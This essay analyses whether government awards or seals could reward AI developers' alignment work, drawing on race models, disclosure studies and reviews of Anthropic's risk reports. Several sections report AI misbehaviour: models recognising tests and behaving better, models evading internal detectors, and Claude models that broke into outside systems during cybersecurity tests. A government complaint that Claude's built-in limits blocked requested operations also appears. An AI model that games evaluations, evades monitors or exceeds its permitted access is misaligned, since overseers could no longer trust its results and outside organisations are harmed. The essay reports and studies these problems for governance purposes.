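In *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007), contestants value status, measured as the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones. Total status is always zero. In a group of five with one winner, for example, the winner has a status of +4 and the others have −1 each. An organiser who wants the most total effort should put exactly one contestant in the top class, whatever the spread of ability. The others should each have a separate rank if able contestants are fairly common, but should share one class if able contestants are rare enough. Even when separate ranks are best, the best two-class design produces at least half as much effort.

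The two results differ because the models make different assumptions. In Dubey and Geanakoplos's model, students either work or shirk, and luck affects their scores. In Moldovanu and colleagues' model, contestants can choose any level of effort, don't know one another's ability and are ranked by effort alone. Frontier developers are few, have some idea of one another's abilities and would face fallible judges, so Dubey and Geanakoplos's model is probably the closer match.

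Both papers are about people, but a company, unlike a student in an exam hall, can leave. Four of the five contestants above have negative status and would rather not be in the contest. In a version of Moldovanu and colleagues' model where money determines status and contestants can leave, the organiser has to pay each loser just enough to stay, and the best design has only two classes, with one winner in the top class and everyone else in the other. A detailed ranking of every developer therefore suits a public rating, which firms cannot opt out of, better than a voluntary seal.

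### Developers who are also racing each other

The $3 million delay cost was a fixed number, but in a race the cost of delay depends on what competitors do and on how much the first to finish stands to gain. Several models centre on this dependence.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards rivals. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each team settles on

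s = μ / (n × enmity), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If there are only two teams and their enmity is halved, it falls to zero.

The model has no award, but one can be added by giving every team recognition worth r for complete safety, and proportionately less for partial safety, whether or not it wins the race. The formula then becomes s = μ × (1/n + r) / enmity. In the two-team case, recognition worth a tenth as much as winning the race raises safety from 0.5 to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 40%. But winning the race here means owning the first transformative AI, and it is hard to imagine a government seal being worth a tenth of that.

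Armstrong and colleagues also found that, with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each knows the other's skill, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. A scheme that made developers publish detailed results on what their models can do might have this effect, although the paper doesn't consider knowledge about safety.

A more recent model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), suggests the opposite. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of play, the leader races to a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until that research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety research, both pause, and the threat of a future race can sustain the pause without an award. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of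 Frontier AI*, reports that the same work shows such pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Whether a scheme should publish capability results therefore depends on whether developers are trying to outrun each other or to hold each other to an agreement.

### Rewarding safe developers or punishing unsafe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments in a model where two teams race over many rounds. A safe team pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, s. The first team to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe team has probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour has been more successful.

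At s = 1.5, safe behaviour spreads by itself if the risk p is above 78%. Below 33%, cutting corners is better in the model even for the group as a whole. Incentives are needed between 33% and 78%, where everyone would be better off if development were safe but the population drifts towards unsafe development.

A reward in this model means that a safe team helps another safe team to move faster, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge, and slows itself down a little by doing so. Teams that give such rewards hold their own against unsafe ones when

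p > 1 − (1 + speed gained by the recipient − speed lost by the giver) / (3s).

If the recipient gains no more than the giver loses, giving rewards works no better than simply being safe. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, which lowers the threshold from 78% to 44%. Teams that give rewards still remain rare, because safe teams that accept rewards but never give them do better.

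A government could solve that last problem, since it isn't in the race and loses no speed by helping. But its reward would have to make careful developers faster, which a medal does not do. Material incentives such as computing time, quicker permits or access to public contracts might. Speeding up careful developers is harmless in the model because safe teams never cause disasters there. But a real developer that is only more careful than its competitors could still cause one, and the extra speed could make it happen sooner.

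Punishment, which slows an unsafe team down, works under a wider range of conditions than rewards do, even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. But very effective punishment also suppresses risk-taking where it is useful in the model. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment may be stronger once the danger is clearly high. On this model, anyone who already believes that frontier AI is very dangerous should prefer punishment to rewards.

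Small incentives may achieve nothing. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates AI companies, users and regulators from 64 starting points. When rewards and fines were both weak, the population always ended in the same uncooperative state. All three groups behaved well only when rewards and fines were balanced. The paper studies misinformation rather than alignment, but the award that produced no effort once delay cost $4 million a point failed in a similar way.

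### Reputation, speed and falling behind

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, come closest to modelling recognition. Users decide whether to adopt a product, and some of them pay for media reports that identify safe and unsafe developers correctly with probability a. If every user follows such reports, a safe developer wins a customer with probability a and an unsafe one with probability 1 − a. Safety then pays if

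(2a − 1) × value of a customer > cost of safety.

If reporters judge safety with 90% accuracy, it is worthwhile for a developer to spend up to 80% of a customer's value on safety. At 60% accuracy, the limit falls to 20%. Both limits follow from the earlier condition (p − q) × V > C, with reporters as the judges.

Under the same payoffs, once nearly all products are safe, paying for reports wastes money, so users stop checking and unsafe developers can return. In the simulations, safe development collapsed when reports were too unreliable, or when reports or safety cost too much. A free government seal would spare users the cost of checking, but it wouldn't make the judgment more accurate. The model probably overstates the effect of reputation among frontier developers, because the developers in it do not race each other.

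Gan's model covers little beyond the race between developers. Three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Each gains from arriving early but bears only a third of the danger its speed adds. In the main calibration, the labs cross the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The model's inputs come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are illustrations, not estimates.

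The gap between the two outcomes indicates roughly how large an honour would have to be. At the slow pace, a lab that arrived a month earlier would gain about 2.75% of its expected final stake and take on about 0.08% in added danger. An honour would have to make up the difference, roughly 2.7% of that stake for each month of delay. For a company with an expected stake of $500 billion (again an invented figure), that is more than $13 billion a month.

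A smaller honour might still increase safety research without slowing anyone down, but Gan's results suggest that faster racing would cancel part of the benefit. When every lab has to raise safety's share of computing from 5% to 25%, the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, at the expense of customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. If safety research becomes more productive instead, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. An award that persuaded only its winner to slow down would do less than its organisers might hope, since a single lab adopting the common rule's pace achieves 27% of what the rule achieves when it binds all three.

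People in a race do not behave quite as any of these equations predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a game where a safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, with a growing risk of a setback. They had expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Exploratory analysis suggested that players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. These results and the head-start example count against a single award, because a company that is behind in both products and safety would be the most tempted to cut corners and the least likely to win it.

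### What the models leave out

Most of the race models leave out the benefits a recognition scheme offers developers. Han and colleagues model incentives that come from rival developers rather than a government, and they leave reputation to future work. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, although customers are the most likely to reward a seal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists as open questions how public scandals change developers' incentives and which institutions would align firms' competitive goals with safety.

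Han and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Their finding that corner-cutting is sometimes best for everyone is therefore of little use for judging harms to outsiders. The models generally assume that a developer either acts safely or doesn't, but a real company can also spend money on looking safe.

These models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker, although people within real companies disagree. This omission may lead the models to underestimate the effect of awards. A safety team that wants three more weeks of testing could cite the prospect of an award when arguing with the sales department, and might win even if the award were worth less than three weeks of sales. This effect could matter more than the award's monetary value.

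They also treat safety purely as a cost to the developer, apart from any disaster it prevents. Some safety work pays for itself, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. Developers have reason to do this work without an award. The arithmetic above applies to the rest, such as checking how a model would behave in situations that customers will never see.

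## Whether judges can tell safety work from the appearance of it

In the earlier example, the award went to the company with the higher score, and the score differed from real effort only because of luck. Actual judges score what a company shows them. A company can improve what it shows by doing more safety work, but also by polishing its policies, hiring consultants to write its entry, or publishing only the tests its model passes.

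### An award for looking safe

Take the same $40 million award, where each point of score adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning. This time the score is e + a, where e is real effort, which still costs e² million dollars, and a is presentation. Presentation costs only a²/2, because editing a report is cheaper than months of testing. (These figures, like the others below, are invented unless a source is named.)

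An extra point is worth $4 million whether it comes from safety work or presentation, so the developer still chooses e = 2 for safety and adds presentation until a = 4. It spends $4 million on safety and $8 million on presentation, and presentation makes up two thirds of its score.

So far the only harm is wasted money and a misleading score. Delay shifts the mix further toward presentation, because safety work can hold up a release and presentation doesn't. Safety work (e) again falls to 0.5 at the earlier delay cost of $3 million a point and to zero at $4 million, while presentation (a) stays at 4.

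The wrong company may also win. One of two equally careful developers might have a better communications department and be able to produce presentation for half the price. With no delay cost, it would get 8 presentation points instead of 4, score 10 to its rival's 6, and win nine times out of ten.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, shows how an incentive can do harm. In its model, an employee has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employee would do a reasonable amount of each for a fixed wage, but the tasks compete for attention, so a bonus for the measured ones draws attention away from the rest. For example, a bonus for test scores may lead teachers to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer may do best to offer no bonus.

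This is a deduction about individual employees, but it applies easily to a developer whose safety researchers also have to prepare the award entry. Suppose real safety work is worth $3 million a point to the developer because it prevents expensive failures, and the developer does 1.5 points of it without an award. The government then offers the $40 million award, but the judges can see only presentation. The same team does the real work and the presentation, so each point of presentation makes real work $1 million a point more expensive, and vice versa. The developer's best choice is 4 points of presentation. Real work then costs at least $4 million a point but is still worth only $3 million, so the developer stops doing the safety work it did without the award.

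If the judges could see real work as clearly as presentation, the same developer would do 3 points of real work and 1 of presentation. The award's effect on safety therefore depends on what judges can observe. The main possibilities are documents, management processes, test results, and the behaviour of models in use.

### What officials can learn from a company's own documents

Documents are the easiest evidence to collect. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American governments with more than 600 public-sector members, asks companies that sell AI to governments to complete a factsheet. The factsheet has 23 open questions on topics such as intended use, training data and performance. The coalition has collected many of these factsheets and keeps the answers in a searchable registry.

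*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed factsheets. Two researchers scored them from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and attended the coalition's meetings.

Officials could usually learn from the factsheets what a product was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top mark on that subject. They could learn much less about how it was made or how well it worked. Twenty-two factsheets got the lowest mark for training data. None got the top mark for performance, and 21 reported no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure of performance but gave no number.

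Even an accuracy figure might not help officials much. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but an official would need to know which questions the vendor asked and whether they resembled what residents ask. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so officials could not compare products either. Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time spent writing a report.

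The interviews suggest that most of this has causes other than dishonesty. Vendors saw the registry as a place to advertise (one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs"), and they worried that competitors could obtain their technical answers through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what it was trained on. Kuehnert and colleagues think the factsheets are useful mainly for starting a conversation. For example, if a vendor claims to control bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask about that process.

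The researchers also asked about a recognition scheme, a "GovAI Stamp of Approval" with badge levels. A vendor would get a score for the quality of its factsheet, and a higher score would bring a higher badge and better incentives. They asked vendors whether this would make the factsheet more worthwhile, and officials what a vendor should have to do to earn the stamp. The paper includes these questions but no answers, so it is not evidence that badges would lead vendors to disclose more. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on factsheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots or system tests.

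That advice seems right, because the proposed badge would reward the document. The rubric measures how specific and useful an answer is, not whether it is true. A vendor could rise a level by describing its tests in detail, even if nobody outside the company had repeated them. Detail still has some deterrent value, because a precise false claim is easier to expose than a vague one like "high accuracy".

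These vendors all sell to American local governments and volunteered a factsheet, so the sample excludes companies that disclose nothing. Frontier developers publish far more about their models than the average vendor in the sample, but judges would still have to decide how much of it to believe.

### Procedures, tests and behaviour in use

Officials who could not judge a product often looked for certificates against ISO standards or SOC 2, a type of security audit, as a sign of sound basic practice. The certificate that Gyeonggi province received for its AI governance is similar evidence. It shows that somebody is responsible and that rules exist, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the rules covered everything they were supposed to.

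Anthropic, for example, runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. They are a serious safeguard, and the company first released models with them in May 2025. But until April 2026 the filters did not run on its contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An inspector who visited in December 2025 would have found working filters and might not have thought to ask which chats bypassed them. The public learned about the unfiltered chats because Anthropic disclosed them.

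Test results are weaker evidence than they look, because a test of ability mostly shows the least that a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. The tasks were meant to provide a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but they failed to, and METR concluded that it would need harder ones. It still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

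Tests of alignment have a different problem. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It was also the main point of disagreement in METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. A jury that sees only a perfect score cannot tell whether the model is well aligned or just recognises tests.

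Specialists report other problems with the tools they use to test models. FAR.AI, a research organisation, held a workshop for nearly 200 people in July 2026. Its summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes detectors inside models that the models learn to evade, tests that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment, and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the experts who grade them. An award jury would have to use the same tools or trust the company's account of them.

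Watching what models actually do avoids some of the artificiality, but serious misbehaviour may be very rare. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told the environment was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident among them, from January.

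Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If each incident had left one transcript, a jury reading 100,000 of the 481 million at random would have had less than one chance in a thousand of seeing any of them. A jury without access to the transcripts would have had no chance, and would have had to treat a company that never searched as equally clean as one that searched and found nothing.

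### When expert reviewers cannot rule out misalignment

METR's reviews of Anthropic test the second premise better than any existing award does, because the reviewers are specialists and have seen material that the public has not. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It made eight main claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. Anthropic claimed only that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to help against pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

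In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

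The reviewers had the internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A jury working from the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too generously.

This was still a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

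Low risk is a poor basis for an alignment award when it comes from limited capability. Suppose risk is the chance that a model is misaligned, times the chance that it could then cause a catastrophe, times the chance that safeguards fail. These figures are 20%, 1% and 50% for developer A, and 1%, 20% and 50% for developer B. Both have a risk of 0.1%, but only B has done well on alignment. When A's next model becomes as capable as B's, A's risk rises to 2%, even though its safety work hasn't changed. A jury that honoured low risk could not tell A from B, and would find it easiest to honour companies with the least capable models.

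METR had reached a similar split verdict in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. The evidence included a survey about staff's use of the model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An award jury would probably have read only the summary of the survey.

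More access to a developer's data helps judges assess its safety work, but only up to a point. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

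An award jury that relied on METR would have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. That may be reasonable, since METR disclosed both the redactions and its own uncertainty, but the jury would then be giving an award without adding anything to METR's assessment.

A jury with only public documents and a few weeks could certify that a developer had published a risk assessment and that outside reviewers had reached a particular conclusion about it. It could not certify that the developer's models are aligned, a conclusion that specialists who had seen more did not reach.

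The jury would also have to compare developers, and one that lets reviewers in will have many documented faults and may look worse than a rival that lets nobody in. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its own estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and judges who rewarded low self-reported risk would have marked it down. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses further disclosures in the August document, including training directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. An award gives developers a reason to document less unless judges count missing evidence against them.

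### Honouring what outsiders can verify

A government could avoid judging alignment by honouring developers' practices that outsiders can check, such as admitting independent testers, disclosing incidents, and protecting employees who raise concerns. This is the best reply to the measurement problem, and it means much of the second premise still holds.

Outside testing is a good candidate because a jury can read the agreement, which sets out how many testers the developer admits, what they can see, and who can block publication. The October review described above had weak terms, since it covered one internal report and gave Anthropic a veto. On October 15, Anthropic announced much stronger terms. Six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026,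 *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic could still redact confidential material in METR's November assessment, but METR was free to say that Anthropic had done so. Judges could place these two arrangements at different levels of a graded seal without knowing how to test a model.

A jury can check how quickly a company finds and discloses incidents by comparing dates. The fourth break-in happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August and published an account on September 9. A scheme could set a deadline for disclosure after discovery, and promise that a company would not lose its seal over an incident it reported on time. To assess staff protection, the jury could read employment and severance agreements, check that complaints reach someone outside the management chain, and interview former employees in confidence.

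Requiring developers to give testers full access can help judges tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose this access costs a careful developer $10 million in staff time, while a careless developer expects to lose $60 million once the testers publish what they find. An award worth $40 million will attract the careful developer but not the careless one. A well-written policy document doesn't separate them this way, because it costs both about the same. Testing doesn't separate them either if the testers are unable to find the faults or not free to report them, so the terms of access matter more than the fact that testing took place.

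Holmström and Milgrom's problem remains, because the scheme still rewards some tasks and not others. But their model also implies that rewarding a measured task can increase effort on an unmeasured one if the first makes the second easier. Outside testing may have this effect. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was assembling transcripts for METR, so preparing for outsiders helped it learn what its own models had done. One case is weak evidence, but a government could reasonably prefer inputs of this kind to ones that only generate paperwork.

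*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin by listing steps that had hurt the company commercially and improved safety. The steps included strong biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model, and support for SB 53, a California AI law. Calvin's own list included $500 billion in computing deals and the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive but thinks that other considerations forced the company to take several of those steps.

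A jury that accepted whatever sacrifices a company chose to mention would again be judging presentation. It would do better to decide beforehand which actions qualify and ask every developer about all of them. Even then, a real sacrifice can leave gaps in protection. The biological safeguards on Amodei's list, for example, did not run on the contractors' chats.

Companies will find low-effort ways to provide most inputs. They can invite a friendly tester for a week, limit the test to one model, or report a dozen trivial incidents. Regular reassessment would make some of this harder. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment risk than the current practice of assessing a single model at release. An annual seal for the developer would suit such assessments better than a permanent certificate for a model.

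The inputs closest to alignment effort, such as staff and computing power, are among the hardest to verify because the totals depend so much on what a company calls alignment. A developer needs a team that trains its models to follow instructions in order to sell them. It could move that whole team into its "alignment" budget and report a large increase without changing anyone's work. An auditor could confirm every salary and still not know how many of those people were looking for behaviour that customers would never notice.

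## Who rewards a recognised company, and how much

The $40 million award in the earlier examples was hypothetical. A real award's value depends on how customers, investors, staff and governments respond to it. Researchers know a good deal about how some of these groups say they would respond, but much less about how they have responded.

### Users like labels when researchers ask about them

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how ordinary users react to such labels. The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents, matched to the census by age and gender. Each respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval), and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the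 Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss mark for digital services. Its auditors check 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Respondents then rated the same two uses again, this time assuming the AI had earned the label.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
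| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label made more difference when the stakes were higher, but respondents still trusted a labelled system for diagnosis, hiring or loans less than an unlabelled one for music, routes or prices. When asked directly, 81% of respondents preferred an AI with a label, but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns. Some interviewees wanted to know how often the AI was right, which the label doesn't cover, and some feared that it would encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees found that "fair user interaction" covered what they expected. Alignment would presumably be even harder to explain on a label.

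The survey design probably overstates the label's effect. The same people rated the same uses before and after an introduction to the label, all within 15 minutes, and many could have guessed how their answers were expected to change. They also didn't have to choose a product or give anything up.

*Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) tested labels with levels, similar to a graded seal. The 102 participants (average age 27) rated imaginary voice assistants and smart fridges that carried a low, intermediate or high label for data security and privacy. Trust rose and anxiety fell with each higher level. Participants trusted products with no label about as much as those with the intermediate label.

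This is a problem for a voluntary seal, because only companies at the top level have a reason to display it. A company at the lowest level would lose trust by displaying its label, and one in the middle would gain nothing. Without a public rating, customers give companies below the top level the benefit of the doubt.

Pfeuffer also showed participants two labelled products and asked how much more, in percent, they would pay for the better one. The wider the gap between the labels, the more they offered. But this differs a lot from shopping, where buyers weigh a label against the price and many other features, and the question itself implies that the better label deserves a premium. Stated trust is also an unreliable guide to how much people say they would pay. Participants trusted products more when the label was in words, but offered a bigger premium when it was a picture.

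Both experiments concern individuals and imagined products, and the labels are mostly about data. They make it plausible that users would welcome a government seal on a chatbot, but don't show that users would switch chatbots to get one.

### Investors who want responsible companies but can't pick them out

Even a slight preference among investors for safer companies could be worth a lot to a company raising money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in spring 2026, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. If a reputation for safety had persuaded investors to pay 1% more per share, the company would have received another $650 million for the same stake.

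Reframe Venture, which trains venture capital firms in responsible AI, worked with two partner organisations to survey 56 venture capital investors between September 2025 and February 2026. In *Pioneering VC Survey*, Fehlinger (2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. The figure was 83% among those with more than five years' experience.

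Few of them felt able to act on this belief. Only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house, while 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance questions in general. These figures come from ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by Oliver Nixon, who led the research. Nixon also reports that about half of the respondents expected their own investors to bring up responsible AI when they next sought money.

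Investors who believe that careful companies do better, but can't tell which companies are careful, should value someone who can. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, use the survey to make this argument for independent certification. They compare the AI market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones discount every seller's claims. In such a market, a company that pays for safety teams and outside testing can't charge more than one that merely calls itself responsible.

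The diagnosis seems right, but a seal solves the problem only if the certifier can see what investors can't. METR's specialists could not rule out misalignment at Anthropic even with confidential material, so a ministry might face the same problem as the investors who rely on its seal.

There are also reasons to doubt that the 73% would pay for the kind of safety at issue here. The survey's organisers promote responsible AI. Over 90% of respondents saw major investment opportunities in tools for it, such as assurance and governance software, so some may have been thinking of start-ups that sell those tools. Venture capital firms put much of their money into young companies, and most young AI companies build on somebody else's model. An investor who believes that responsible companies succeed may still pay nothing extra for responsibility if they expect it to increase sales anyway.

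### When the state is the customer

A government can reward a recognised company directly by buying from it. In October 2025, Dubai's finance department called for public AI contracts to be reserved for seal holders. According to the Dubai Media Office, public bodies must also tell AI suppliers and consultants that the seal is a requirement, which sounds more like a rule than advice. The announcement sets no minimum tier, so a company in Tier E is as eligible as one in Tier S.

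A supplier that wants public contracts would now apply for the seal even if no private customer had heard of it. This weakens the claim that recognition works through reputation, and it makes any rise in applications after October 2025 poor evidence that companies value the honour. A better test would be to count the applicants that never bid for government work.

Reputation may still matter. The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* describes a market full of exaggerated claims, including a shopping app that supposedly ran on AI but relied on workers in the Philippines and Romania. An official who can't tell whether such claims are true can rely on the seal instead, and a private buyer might follow the official's lead. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, approves of the idea but told the newspaper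 that it could fail if certification becomes "a box-ticking exercise".

Papakonstantinou and colleagues see public purchasing as necessary. They concede that many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand, and that a certificate would be "informationally interesting but commercially weak" if purchasing rules left it out and insurers and investors ignored it. By that reasoning, Dubai was sensible to tie its seal to government contracts. But contracts strengthen the incentive to do whatever the seal measures, which in Dubai is mainly a company's contribution to the local economy. A seal for outside testing, backed by the same purchasing rule, might lead more companies to have their systems tested.

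### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In the most informative recent case, a government penalised a developer instead of rewarding it. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, stopped buying from a frontier developer because the developer would not drop two limits on how customers could use its model. Such limits are a safety practice and not alignment effort, but the case shows how several audiences respond when a developer visibly loses business over a principle.

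Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26.

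The next day Hegseth publicly directed the Department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI took Anthropic's place on a deal worth up to $200 million.

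The government argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government, and that the Pentagon denied any intention of using Claude for the two prohibited purposes. The government also complained that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred Claude from an operation already under way overseas (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Government lawyers added that the Pentagon can't inspect an AI model as it would a piece of hardware, because models are so large and opaque. The judges face the same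 measurement problem, and in this case the buyer responded by no longer trusting the supplier.

Anthropic calls the designation retaliation. After Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic wrote that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In court it pointed out that the Department considered Claude too risky for contractors to use but still required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

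Two courts have disagreed in cases brought under different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, finding that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising it, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the security concern and found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favours more regulation of AI. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

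The Pentagon can probably keep refusing to buy Claude, whoever wins the case. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order blocks the wider punishment but leaves the military free to choose another supplier. So a government that rewards safety practices through its purchasing can also stop buying from a developer that is more cautious than it would like.

### How customers, staff and investors reacted

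Consumers reacted within hours. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, an app-tracking company. On Saturday, February 28, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when it reached the top of Apple's US app chart. Unlike participants in the label experiments, people were spending money, and Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% and then 25%, or about 60% over the two days.

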